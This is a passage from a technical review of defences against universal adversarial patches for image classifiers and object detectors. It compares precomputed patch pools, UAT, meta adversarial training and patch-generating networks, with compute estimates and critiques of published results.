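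By the earlier rule of thumb for forward and backward passes, one UAT update takes about as much compute as 1.7 ordinary updates, and one full MAT update takes about as much as six.

A fairer comparison would start every method from image crops and tune the step size separately for each. It would give UAT the same compute as MAT, through either more steps per batch or longer training, and try several group sizes for SAT. Ideally, a team with no method of its own in the test would run it. Better settings might raise UAT's score considerably, but UAT would still depend on how a single patch changes during training.

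### Later uses of a single patch

The 2026 experiments by Bayer and colleagues also show that training on one patch gives a model only narrow protection, although each round started with a new patch from random pixels. They tested each detector on four patches it had not trained on, made with the same settings and against the same detectors as the training patches. Detectors trained on only the latest patch did better than the undefended detector against first-round patches, but remained vulnerable to patches from later rounds.

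Other recent work on universal attacks has not retested UAT or SAT. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) cites both as defences but compares its own method with PGD training on image-specific noise. That method fine-tunes the model on images altered to imitate the effect of universal perturbations inside the network, without using the perturbations themselves.

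In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) train a patch alongside OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tune only the visual encoder, which converts an image into vectors for the language model. One patch carries over from batch to batch and receives $K$ attack steps in each. These steps push the encoder's output away from its output on the clean image and disrupt the match between image and instruction. The encoder then learns to give the same output with the patch as the original encoder gave without it. The patch search needs gradients only through the encoder, so it avoids passes through the large language model.

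Xu and colleagues report that their method better resists their own attack and earlier patch attacks aimed at the robot's movements. Unlike UAT, it resets the patch to random pixels after a fixed number of updates, "to prevent overfitting to a specific patch". The resets let the search follow several paths during training, but each path still starts from random pixels. Starting this way left UAT vulnerable to patches initialized from image crops.

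## Pools of patches computed before training

A trainer can also leave the patch search out of the training loop entirely. The trainer first attacks an existing model, usually an undefended version of the same network, and stores the resulting universal patches $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P$. Training then pastes a randomly chosen patch from this pool at a random placement. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,r\sim\mathcal{R}}\Big[\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta_j,r)),y\big)\Big].$$

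Training with a precomputed pool replaces the inner maximum with an average over fixed patches. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, and pasting the patch adds almost no compute.

The trainer has to decide how often to paste a patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues pasted one with a probability of 50% at each training step, and Bayer and colleagues with a probability of 25% for each person in the image. Bayer and colleagues warn that a detector trained too often on people with patches may treat the patch as part of a person and report people who are not there. If patches are too rare, the detector does not become robust.

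### Spreading the cost over the run

Suppose that optimizing one patch takes as much compute as $M$ ordinary updates, and that the training run has $U$ updates. Each update then costs, on average,

$$1+\frac{P\,M}{U}$$

times as much as an ordinary one. The strong test attack of Metzen and colleagues needs the equivalent of 1,250 ordinary updates per patch. Ten such patches cost 12,500 updates, which adds 12.5% to a run of 100,000 updates. Five PGD steps at every update would add 500%. The trainer can also use the same pool for several runs, for example to compare learning rates, and so pay for it only once.

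A pool saves less when making each patch takes a lot of compute relative to the training run. On nuScenes, Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimized each universal patch for 100 epochs on 26,030 sequences of camera frames and trained the undefended detector for 100 epochs on 52,060. Each patch therefore needed half as many forward and backward passes as the training run. Their training with five PGD steps took as long as five ordinary runs, so making a pool of eight patches would have cancelled the saving. If an attack step takes only two thirds of the work of an ordinary update, the limit is 12 patches. The pool may have required no extra compute, since they reused patches already made to attack the undefended detector, but a trainer who starts without patches has to count the compute for making them.

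A pool can also consist of attacked images, each made once before training. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on such a pool in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, though their attacks used noise over the whole image rather than patches. One of the slower attacks, OSFD, took 44 seconds per image on an Nvidia Titan RTX, or about 61 hours for the 5,011 training images of VOC2007. Repeating it in each of the 50 epochs of fine-tuning would have taken about 128 days (our calculation).

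### Why a fixed pool protects poorly

A fixed pool has two weaknesses, the first of which is its size. If the nuScenes detector trained for as long as the undefended one and half of its examples carried a patch, it saw about 2.6 million patched examples, and each of the ten patches in the pool appeared about 260,000 times. A network could learn to ignore these ten patterns without becoming much more robust to others. A larger pool would help.

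The other weakness is that the patches become less effective as the model changes, and even an unlimited supply from the same source would not fix this. To find patches that exploit the updated model's remaining errors, the trainer has to attack that model, or at least one that has already learned to resist the old patches.

A tester can separate the two problems with patches that the model has not seen. If the model resists the pool but fails on new patches made against the old model, the pool was too small or too uniform. If it resists both but fails on patches made against itself, the pool is out of date. Bayer and colleagues' detectors resisted unseen first-round patches better than those from later rounds, which suggests that the age of the patches is a large part of the problem, at least for person detection.

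### The result on nuScenes

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a two-class detector on a fixed pool of patches. Its mAP under attack was 9.13%, so the pool gave about 48% of the improvement that five-step training gave. They tested each detector with universal patches newly optimized against it, so outdated patches did not inflate the score of the pool-trained detector. Its mAP on clean images was 27.24%, almost the same as the undefended detector's.

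Despite achieving half of the improvement, the pool-trained detector still lost two thirds of its clean score under attack, compared with a little over a third for the detector trained with five steps.

The patch that fooled the pool-trained detector also had more green and yellow pixels than the patch that fooled the undefended detector. This is consistent with the detector having learned to resist the old patterns but not new ones. The evidence is weak, though, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not report the detector's score on the pool itself. A high score would have shown that the detector had learned the pool but failed to generalize, while a low score would have suggested that it needed longer training.

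They also do not state how many patches were in the pool. If they used only three, the result would be weak evidence of how well a pool of 100 could work, but if they already used 100, adding more from the same source would probably not help much.

A detector trained on newly generated five-step noise, without any patches, had an mAP of 12.83% under the same kind of patch attack, which was better than the detector trained on old patches. This may not hold in general, because the noise-trained detector for cars alone did worse under a patch attack than the undefended one. Against universal noise of up to 5/255, the two patch-trained detectors were almost equally weak, with an mAP of 6.01% for the one trained on the pool and 7.02% for the one trained on five-step patches.

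### Refreshing and enlarging the pool

The obvious remedy for an outdated pool is to make new patches periodically. If making each patch takes as much compute as $M$ ordinary updates, and the trainer replaces all $P$ patches every $R$ updates, training takes $1+PM/R$ times the usual compute. With ten patches and $M = 1{,}250$, replacing the pool every 10,000 updates takes 2.25 times the usual compute. Replacing it every 2,500 updates takes six times the usual compute, the same as five PGD steps per update. A fixed pool is the special case in which $R$ is the length of the whole run.

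Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried refreshing a pool once, using faint noise instead of patches, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They computed ten universal perturbations for an image classifier, fine-tuned it on perturbed images for five epochs, and then attacked it with a new perturbation. The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After they computed ten new perturbations against the fine-tuned network and trained for another five epochs, the fooling rate rose slightly, to 80.0%.

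The second round may have failed because the new pool replaced the old one and the network lost some of its earlier resistance, as Bayer and colleagues' detectors did when trained only on the newest patches. Five epochs may also have been too few, and the difference of 3.8 percentage points could be due to chance in the search for the perturbation.

Keeping old patches adds almost no overhead, since they take up little memory and each update still uses only one patch per image or object. But each patch appears less often as the pool grows. If every round adds three patches, the newest three make up only a fifth of the pool by the fifth round. A trainer could correct for this by choosing new patches more often.

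In their largest experiment, Bayer and colleagues accumulated 15 training patches over five rounds, which took about 52 hours to optimize at 3.5 hours each. The test patches, four in each of six rounds, took about 84 hours (our calculation). Every round also included another 100 epochs of training. Refreshing the pool within a single run avoids these extra epochs but gives each set of patches less time to affect the model.

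The detectors in this experiment did better overall than those in an experiment that added one patch per round and kept the old ones. But each experiment had its own test patches, so weaker attacks could have caused the difference. To check this, Bayer and colleagues tried the patches on 21 undefended YOLO detectors. Average precision was lower under the patches from the three-patch experiment in rounds 3, 4 and 6. They take this as a sign that those patches had become weaker, but a lower score means a patch does more damage. The result therefore fits better with more robust detectors than with weaker patches, although damage to undefended detectors is only an indirect measure of a patch's strength against hardened ones.

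### Training against all earlier opponents

Perolat and colleagues treat the alternation between attacker and trainer as a game in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). They adapt fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Let $J(\theta,\delta)$ again be the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on images with patch $\delta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the undefended model. Round $n$ then consists of two optimizations:

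$$\delta_n\approx\arg\max_\delta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}J(\theta_i,\delta),\qquad
\theta_n\approx\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\delta_i).$$

The second is training on an accumulated pool. The first differs from the method of Bayer and colleagues, who optimized new patches only against the latest detector. A patch that must also fool all earlier detectors may exploit errors the detectors share, which are the errors that training has so far failed to remove. But it may be less effective against the latest detector than a patch made for that detector alone.

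Optimizing against every earlier model also increases the computation each search needs. In round $n$, each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through $n$ models, so ten rounds take as much computation as 55 single-model searches instead of ten. The trainer could choose one earlier model at random for each step, but the gradients would vary more and the search might need more steps.

The original form of fictitious play also keeps every classifier and predicts with one chosen at random. Perolat and colleagues consider storing them all impractical, so they use an approximation. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies converge to an equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where neither side can compute an exact best response. The theory is therefore a reason to keep old patches and models, but it does not show how many rounds are enough.

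### Ready-made patches as training material

A trainer without enough compute to optimize a pool might use published patches. Pintor and colleagues offer ImageNet-Patch for testing, a set of ten patches of 50×50 pixels, each about 5% of a 224×224 image. They optimized each patch on 20 photographs for 5,000 epochs, against three networks at once. This took 300,000 single-image passes per patch and three million for the set, which equals a little over two epochs on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images if the networks are similar in size to the one being trained. ImageNet training commonly runs for dozens of epochs, so even a much larger pool of this kind would be feasible.

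Optimizing against three networks makes the patches less dependent on the errors of any one of them. But all three networks are undefended, so the patches may become harmless early in training. Each patch also pushes the model towards one label, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". A model could learn to resist these ten patches and remain vulnerable to an attacker who would accept any wrong label. Once a model has trained on ImageNet-Patch, it is no longer a fair test of that model.

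The 94 patches in the 2025 benchmark are a more varied source of training patches for detectors. They greatly improved the patch-finding network in Segment and Complete (SAC) but hardly helped another defence. Neither result shows how well a detector trained on such a pool would find objects despite a patch. SAC's own method does not show this either, because its patch finder trains on patches made against itself. Winter and colleagues note that training on noisy-looking patches limits SAC's success against natural-looking ones.

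It also matters which objects the patches are placed on. *AdROD* (2026), a study of driving detectors, tests two detectors trained on solid patches against semi-transparent patterns that hide stop signs. The one trained with patches on people did noticeably worse than the one trained with patches on stop signs. A large pool made for person detection may therefore be of little use for traffic signs.

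### Mixing different attacks

Winter and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on what should go into a pool, although none of it concerns patches. They fine-tuned the YOLOv3 detector on images attacked in advance by several methods. CAA and EBAD make the detector mislabel objects, OSFD disturbs both labels and boxes, and PhantomSponges causes false detections by adding one universal pattern. The table gives mAP in percent, with a required overlap of 50%. For CAA and EBAD, it shows results at the highest strengths tested.

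| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under EBAD by 11.3 points and barely lowered it under OSFD. Training with the single universal pattern from PhantomSponges protected well against that pattern but much less against the other attacks, as expected from a pool with only one pattern.

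However, Winter and colleagues appear to have optimized the test attacks against the original detectors rather than the hardened ones. The detector trained on EBAD images scored 68.7% on clean images and 70.0% under a weaker version of EBAD, and an attack optimized against that detector would be unlikely to raise its score. The mixed pool therefore protects well against a range of old attacks, but an adaptive attacker might still find new ones.

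Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised mAP under the weaker EBAD attack from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training on images more like the test images, but if the attack was made for the old weights, part of the gain could come from the attack being out of date. Under OSFD, which transfers well between detectors, mAP rose only from 6.6% to 8.3%. For a fixed pool, patches that fool several different models are therefore probably a better choice than patches that do the most damage to one.

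Winter and colleagues recommend attacking every training image, because adding clean images greatly reduced robustness and recovered little clean accuracy. With CAA, reducing the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0% and raised clean mAP by about two points. This may not apply to patches, because a detector that sees a patch on every object could learn to treat the patch as a sign of an object.

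## A pool of patches that keeps learning during training

The patches in a fixed pool become less effective as the model changes. Training on a single patch that changes along with the model, as in UAT, protects only against similar patches. Meta adversarial training (MAT), by Metzen and colleagues, maintains a pool of patches and keeps improving it during training. Each time the trainer uses a stored patch, a short attack adapts it to the current model, and MAT saves part of the change to the pool.

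MAT's name comes from meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a few optimization steps will solve a new task. The starting point is usually a network's weights, chosen so that the network can learn from a handful of examples. In MAT, the starting points are patches, and each task is to attack the model in its current state. The model trains in the ordinary way and needs no adaptation afterwards.

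### The algorithm

The pool holds $P$ patches $\Xi_1,\dots,\Xi_P$. Each patch $\Xi_j$ keeps the same target class $t_j$ (the wrong label it should produce) and step size $\alpha_j$ for the whole run. The trainer assigns the classes in rotation and draws each step size from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0001 and 0.1. In the full version, each patch starts as a training image of its target class, shrunk to patch size.

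For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the trainer then does the following:

1. The trainer draws $F$ stored patches at random, gives each a random placement, and runs a forward pass on each. The search starts from the patch and placement with the highest loss for the true label. With $F=1$, the trainer takes one random patch and needs no forward pass to choose it.
2. Starting from $\delta^{(0)}=\Xi_j$, the trainer takes $K$ steps of I-FGSM towards the target class:

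$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta^{(k)}-\alpha_j\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(A(x,\delta^{(k)},r)),t_j)\big)\Big).$$

3. The model trains on the image with the finished patch, $A(x,\delta^{(K)},r)$, and the true label $y$.
4. The trainer moves the stored patch part of the way towards the finished one:

$$\Xi_j\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi_j+\sigma\,\delta^{(K)}.$$

The minus sign in step 2 makes the attack lower the loss for the target class, so the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. The update in step 4 is REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018. This update requires no additional forward or backward passes.

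On Tiny ImageNet, the full version uses $P=1{,}000$, $F=5$, $K=5$ and $\sigma=0.25$, which gives five stored patches for each of the 200 classes. The published pseudocode draws one more candidate than the text describes, so code that follows it exactly would compare six patches instead of five.

For example, one colour value of one pixel in a stored patch might be 0.40. With a step size of 0.04, the attack might move it in five steps to 0.44, 0.48, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52. The model trains on the patch with the value 0.52. With $\sigma=0.25$, the pool then stores $0.75\times0.40+0.25\times0.52=0.43$, and the next search from this patch starts from 0.43.

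When several images in a batch start from the same stored patch, REPTILE averages their results. If a second image had moved the same value down to 0.36, the average would be 0.44 and the stored value would rise only to 0.41. Averaging tends to cancel changes that suit one image but not another and lets changes that work on many images accumulate, so the stored patches can become universal even though each search uses only one image. With batches of 128 images and a pool of 1,000 patches, few images share a patch, so most of this averaging happens over successive batches.

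### Why a few steps are enough

Ordinary adversarial training discards every patch after a single use, so with $K=5$ no patch gets more than five attack steps. MAT stores 1,000 patches and reuses them as starting points. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so 75 epochs of MAT include 7.5 million five-step searches. On average, each stored patch is the starting point for 7,500 of them and receives 37,500 attack steps (our calculation). Both methods take the same number of steps in total.

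At the smallest step size, 0.0001, a five-step search moves a pixel by at most 0.0005, which is useless when the search starts from random pixels. MAT keeps a quarter of that movement after each search, so over 7,500 searches a pixel could in principle move by 0.94, nearly the whole brightness range.

A stored patch is a good start only if the model has not changed too much since the patch was last used. On average, a patch is reused after about eight batches. By the earlier bound for warm starts, the gap between its loss and the best patch's loss can grow by up to about $16c$ over that interval, where $c$ is the most that one model update changes the loss on any patch. A pool ten times as large would make the interval ten times as long, so a larger pool gives more variety but its patches are less up to date. Metzen and colleagues found that larger pools gave better robustness in their experiments,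 and they recommend choosing $P$ roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

REPTILE also improves a patch specifically as a starting point. Write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss on the target class. If no pixel reaches 0 or 1, steps 2 and 4 together amount to

$$\Xi_j\leftarrow\Xi_j-\sigma\,\alpha_j\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\delta^{(k)})\big).$$

The $k=0$ term uses the gradient at the stored patch, and each later term uses the gradient at the patch that the attack reaches after $k$ steps. A tiny change to the starting patch usually does not change the signs of the earlier gradients, so it shifts every later patch by the same amount. The gradient at $\delta^{(k)}$ therefore also gives the direction in which to change the starting patch to make the attack more harmful after $k$ steps. With $K=1$, only the first term remains, and $\sigma$ mostly just rescales the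 step.

### From UAT to MAT

With one stored patch, $K=1$, $\sigma=1$ and no target class, the pool keeps the result of a single signed step, and the next search starts from that result. UAT updates its perturbation in the same way, and Metzen and colleagues describe it as a special case of their procedure.

The match is exact only for the patch update and only for a batch of one image. The original UAT trains the model before updating the perturbation, while MAT trains it on a patch that has just adapted to the current image. On larger batches, UAT takes the sign of the average gradient, while MAT takes a separate signed step for each image and averages the results. If 70 images push a pixel up and 58 push it down, UAT still moves it a full step in one direction, while MAT moves it up by only about 9% of a step.

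A single patch can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. With $C$ classes there are probably at least $C$ such maxima, one for each label a patch can make the model predict. A pool covers more of them, and the fixed target classes keep its patches from all converging on the same weakness. The step sizes also differ, so that patches with large steps search widely and those with small steps refine details.

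Taking several steps makes the training attack stronger, and keeping only a quarter of the change limits how far one image can alter the stored patch. Choosing the worst of $F$ candidates avoids running the attack with a patch that the model already resists on that image. It also makes the search less likely to pick a patch whose target is the correct label.

### Results on Tiny ImageNet

The full version of MAT was 59% accurate on clean images and 53% accurate under the worst of four kinds of universal patch attack. Under that attack, it did almost as well as an undefended model did on clean images (55%). None of the attack settings that Metzen and colleagues tried brought the full version's accuracy below 50%.

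The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs, for the full version and five versions that each change one setting. The last column estimates the compute per update relative to ordinary training, using the earlier rule of thumb for forward and backward passes.

| Version of MAT | Clean | Random start | Start from images | Low-pass patch | Start from earlier patches | Worst | Compute |
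|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 6.0 |
| Pool starts as random pixels | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 | 6.0 |
| No target classes | 58 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 6.0 |
| $\sigma=1$ | 58 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 6.0 |
| $F=1$ | 58 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 52 | 48 | 4.3 |
| $K=1$ | 58 | 55 | 53 | 53 | 46 | 45 | 3.3 |

Starting the pool from images instead of random pixels raised the worst-case accuracy by 30 percentage points, far more than changing any other setting did, and takes no extra passes. The version with random pixels did as well as the full version when the attacker also started from random pixels. Its weakness appeared only under other attacks, as UAT's did.

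Image crops don't protect a model by themselves. Metzen and colleagues also trained a model with CutMix, which pastes unoptimized pieces of other images into each training image, and its worst-case accuracy was 2%, the same as the undefended model's. Training with patches of unoptimized random pixels also gave 2%. The attack steps are evidently necessary, but the experiments don't show whether the pool also has to learn. Running MAT with image starts and $\sigma=0$ would test this, because every search would then begin from an unchanged image. Ordinary adversarial training in this comparison started only from random pixels. When MAT also started from random pixels, it reached 23%, compared with 6% for ordinary adversarial training, so the pool, the targets and the choice among five candidates together added 17 points.

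The versions with $K=1$, with $\sigma=1$ and without targets all did worst against patches that the tester had found in earlier epochs. Under the other three attacks, they were about as robust as the full version or slightly better. The advantage of five steps over one is real, because the patches from earlier epochs do fool the finished model, but attacking only the finished models would not have shown it.

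The result for $K=1$ may be worse than necessary. A stored patch can move by at most $\sigma K\alpha_j$ each time the trainer uses it, which is $1.25\alpha_j$ in the full version but only $0.25\alpha_j$ with one step. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 would restore most of that movement without adding passes, but the table doesn't include this test because it changes only one setting at a time. It also omits the combination of $K=1$ and $F=1$, which would take only about 1.7 times the compute of ordinary training, the same as UAT, and would be the most useful result to have.

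Choosing among candidates improves accuracy more evenly across attacks. Increasing $F$ from one to five raised accuracy by two to three points under each of the three attacks on the finished model and by five points in the worst case. Increasing it to ten produced little further gain.

MAT also remained the most robust model against Patch-RS, but this random search attack was generally weaker than the gradient attacks. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses meta-learning to improve how random search proposes changes, and an attack improved this way would test MAT's robustness more rigorously.

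### Results on traffic lights

In the second experiment, Metzen and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on Bosch Small Traffic Lights, a dataset of street scenes. The patch measures 64×64 pixels in a 1280×704 image and never covers a labelled traffic light during training. The pool holds ten patches because the data have only four classes. The default version initializes the patches with random pixels and uses $F=1$, $K=3$ and $\sigma=0.25$.

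The table gives mAP under attack. All the detectors reached 0.41 on clean images.

| Training | Random start | Low-pass patch | Worst | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| UAT | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| MAT, default | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| MAT, pool starts as image crops | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| MAT, $K=1$ | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| MAT, $K=1$ and one patch | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

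When its pool started from image crops, MAT lost only 0.03 of its clean score. Again, an attack starting from random pixels would have shown almost no difference between the defended detectors. Low-pass patches revealed a difference by causing false detections on or near the patch. Many of these patches look somewhat like traffic lights, although they would not fool a person. Starting the pool from real image crops presumably helps because the detector then trains on similar lookalikes.

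Metzen and colleagues conclude from the last rows that MAT gets worse as its settings approach those of UAT, and that every part of MAT is essential. The UAT row does not fit this explanation, because UAT reached 0.26, well above the 0.17 of MAT with one step and one patch and nearly the same as MAT with one step and ten patches.

The likely reason is the step size. With $K=1$ and a single patch, MAT is almost identical to UAT, except that it draws one step size at random and keeps it for the whole run. The median of the distribution is about 0.003, and $\sigma$ reduces the movement of the stored patch to a quarter of that. UAT used steps of 0.01, so its patch would usually have moved more than ten times as fast. The poor score of 0.17 may therefore be due to one unlucky draw, and some of the improvement from one patch to ten may come from having ten draws. The increase from 0.27 to 0.35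 with three steps instead of one is better evidence for MAT, though the stored patches could also move three times as far in each update.

The comparison also lacks a detector from ordinary adversarial training. This is a serious gap, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues' driving detectors kept most of their average precision with five steps from scratch. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) also supports including one. Its benchmark places patches on 14,651 real traffic signs and adjusts each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. Adversarial training stopped the attacks almost completely, with only a small loss on clean images, but this was an easier test because the attacks had already failed on most images without any defence. Hingun and colleagues believed they were the first to apply adversarial training to patch attacks on detectors, and they did not compare it with MAT.

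### How much extra computation MAT needs

Metzen and colleagues say that MAT requires "little extra computation", which is true compared with ordinary adversarial training when $F=1$. Both methods then need the same number of passes, yet accuracy under attack was 48% for MAT and 6% for ordinary adversarial training. With $F=5$, the extra forward passes add about 38% to the computation, which is more than "little" but far less than an ordinary attack would need to find equally strong patches from random pixels.

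The full version of MAT still needs about six times as much compute per update as standard training. MAT makes adversarial training more effective for a given amount of compute, and lets the trainer choose a smaller $K$ for a given level of protection. But it still runs an attack at every update, which is the main source of the extra compute.

MAT may save computation that pass counts don't include. Ordinary adversarial training, SAT and UAT are all sensitive to the step size, so a careful trainer would repeat the run with several values. MAT covers a wide range of step sizes in one run. It has other settings to choose, such as the pool size and $\sigma$, but on Tiny ImageNet all the versions with image starts ended within eight points of one another.

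The pool is also small enough to store easily. At the same ratio of five patches per class, full-sized ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, would need 5,000 patches. A patch that covers 14% of a 224×224 image measures 84×84 pixels, so the pool would take up about 420 megabytes at four bytes per value. With batches of 128 images, each patch would wait about 40 batches between uses, five times as long as on Tiny ImageNet. It is unknown whether the patches would still be good starting points after that long.

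### Missing tests and later uses

All of these scores come from the group that invented MAT. The group's attacks were unusually thorough, but no independent team seems to have published a re-test by October 2026. The classifier could be re-tested, since its code is public. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, describes the code as an implementation for Tiny ImageNet and dates its last change to January 2021.

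Later papers mention MAT without testing it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claims made for MAT but adds no test of its own. *MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes MAT in its review of earlier work but compares its own method, Meta-AT, with other forms of adversarial training. Despite the similar name, Meta-AT works differently from MAT. It meta-learns the model's weights on images that were attacked in advance, and the model then adapts to a new attack from a few examples.

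The most important missing test of MAT is an attack with image-specific patches. On street scenes, SAT's better resistance to universal noise came with worse resistance to image-specific noise, and the same might happen with MAT. But MAT's training patches adapt to the current image for five steps from a strong starting point, so the model gets some practice against image-specific patches. Running 1,000 steps with several restarts on each test image, as Rao and colleagues did for their models, would show how well MAT resists them.

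The classifier experiment also used small images, one network design, and patches of the same size in training and testing. Metzen and colleagues expect physical attacks to be much harder against MAT models, because an attacker who controls every pixel of a digital patch is stronger than one who has to print it. That argument holds only if the printed patch appears at sizes and places the digital test covered. Their tests varied the patch's position but not its size or angle.

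According to *IPG*, making a new patch at every training iteration is impractical for detectors because there are so many possible placements. MAT made a new patch at every iteration on the traffic-light data, with three attack steps per update, but it used only one patch size and placed the patches away from the objects. Patches that an attacker can attach to any object, in many sizes and shapes, would be much harder to handle.

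Attackers can also use meta-learning to find a starting point. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) uses REPTILE to learn one noise pattern that fools a general-purpose segmentation model on most images and is also a strong starting point for attacks on models fine-tuned from that model. An attacker could similarly learn starting patches against a finished MAT model. Metzen and colleagues did not attack with MAT's own stored patches, so the effect of such an attack is unknown.

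Outside computer vision, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a related method, PATCHER, which protects openly released models against harmful fine-tuning. It reuses attack vectors during training to imitate many-step attacks with less compute. These attacks change the model's weights rather than an image, so PATCHER's success does not show that MAT would hold up against stronger patches.

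## Networks that generate patches in one pass

A generator is a second network trained to output a finished patch in one forward pass, whereas MAT keeps its patches in a pool and still runs several attack steps on every image. The generator's weights carry over from batch to batch, so it doesn't start from scratch each time. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) report that their generator makes a patch in less than a second, while optimizing one universal patch directly takes several minutes.

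### The joint objective and its compute cost

Let $G_\phi$ be a generator with weights $\phi$. Its input $u$ can be a list of random numbers, the image to attack, or both. The trainer then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,u,\,r}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,G_\phi(u),r)),y\big)\Big].$$

The search over pixels has become a search over $\phi$, and the trainer takes only one step of it per batch:

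1. The generator makes patches, and the trainer pastes them into the images.
2. A forward pass through the model gives the loss. The backward pass runs through the model to the patch pixels and on through the generator to $\phi$, and the optimizer changes $\phi$ to raise the loss.
3. The updated generator makes new patches, and the model trains on them with another forward and backward pass.

Updating the generator therefore takes one forward and one backward pass through the model per batch, the same as a single attack step. By the earlier rule of thumb, the whole training update takes about 1.7 times the compute of an ordinary one, not counting passes through the generator.

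The generator's own passes can add a lot of training time. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) timed joint training against faint noise on CIFAR-10. An ordinary epoch took 106.5 seconds, an epoch with a generator took 293.7 seconds, and an epoch of PGD training took 1,310.8 seconds. The generator made an epoch 2.8 times as long, rather than the 1.7 times expected without its own passes, so those passes probably took about as long as another ordinary update. Their generator works at full image resolution, and one that outputs only a small patch could need less compute.

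### An earlier generator for universal noise

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network to turn 100 random numbers into universal noise. On CIFAR-10, noise of up to about 10/255 raised the error of three classifiers to 67%, 75% and 85%, compared with 57%, 68% and 76% for the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

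They also alternated attack and defence for 20 rounds. In each round they trained a generator against the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the generator's noise. The retrained classifier labelled nearly all images with that noise correctly, but the next generator fooled it again. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds, and then neither side improved. The result shows that a classifier can resist one generator and still be vulnerable to another. Joint training might do better than these separate rounds because it updates both networks at every batch.

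### Vax-a-Net

Vax-a-Net adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. Here the classifier under protection takes the place of the second network. The generator receives a random vector $z$ and a target class $t$, the wrong label that the patch should produce. It does not receive the image, so its patches are universal. The two networks minimize different losses:

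$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(A(x,G_\phi(z,t),r)),t)\big],$$

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(A(x,G_\phi(z,t),r)),y)+L(f_\theta(x),y)+2\,L(f_\theta(w),t)\big],$$

where $w$ is a real image of class $t$. Without the last term, the classifier could resist patches by never giving the label $t$ at all. The three terms of $L_f$ each need a forward and backward pass, and the generator update needs a fourth. That makes about 3.7 ordinary updates by the rule of thumb, of which two pay for training on clean images.

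Gittings and colleagues protected three classifiers already trained on ImageNet. The patches are round, cover 1% to 25% of the image, and can appear anywhere in it, rotated by up to 45 degrees. The researchers first trained the generator alone against the frozen classifier until its patches succeeded about 80% of the time, then alternated between training the two networks at every batch. Training took two to three hours on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, which is very little for ImageNet. The 500 "epochs" of the first stage cannot be full passes over the 1.2 million training images, because finishing them in even three hours would mean processing about 55,000 images per second.

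Gittings and colleagues made the test patches with the attack of Brown and colleagues, optimizing them for 1,000 iterations with five restarts. They made one set against the original classifiers and another directly against the defended ones. They do not state how they initialized the patches. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Patch size | Undefended | Defended, patch made against the original | Defended, patch made against the defended model |
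|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.6 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 10% | 6.8 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
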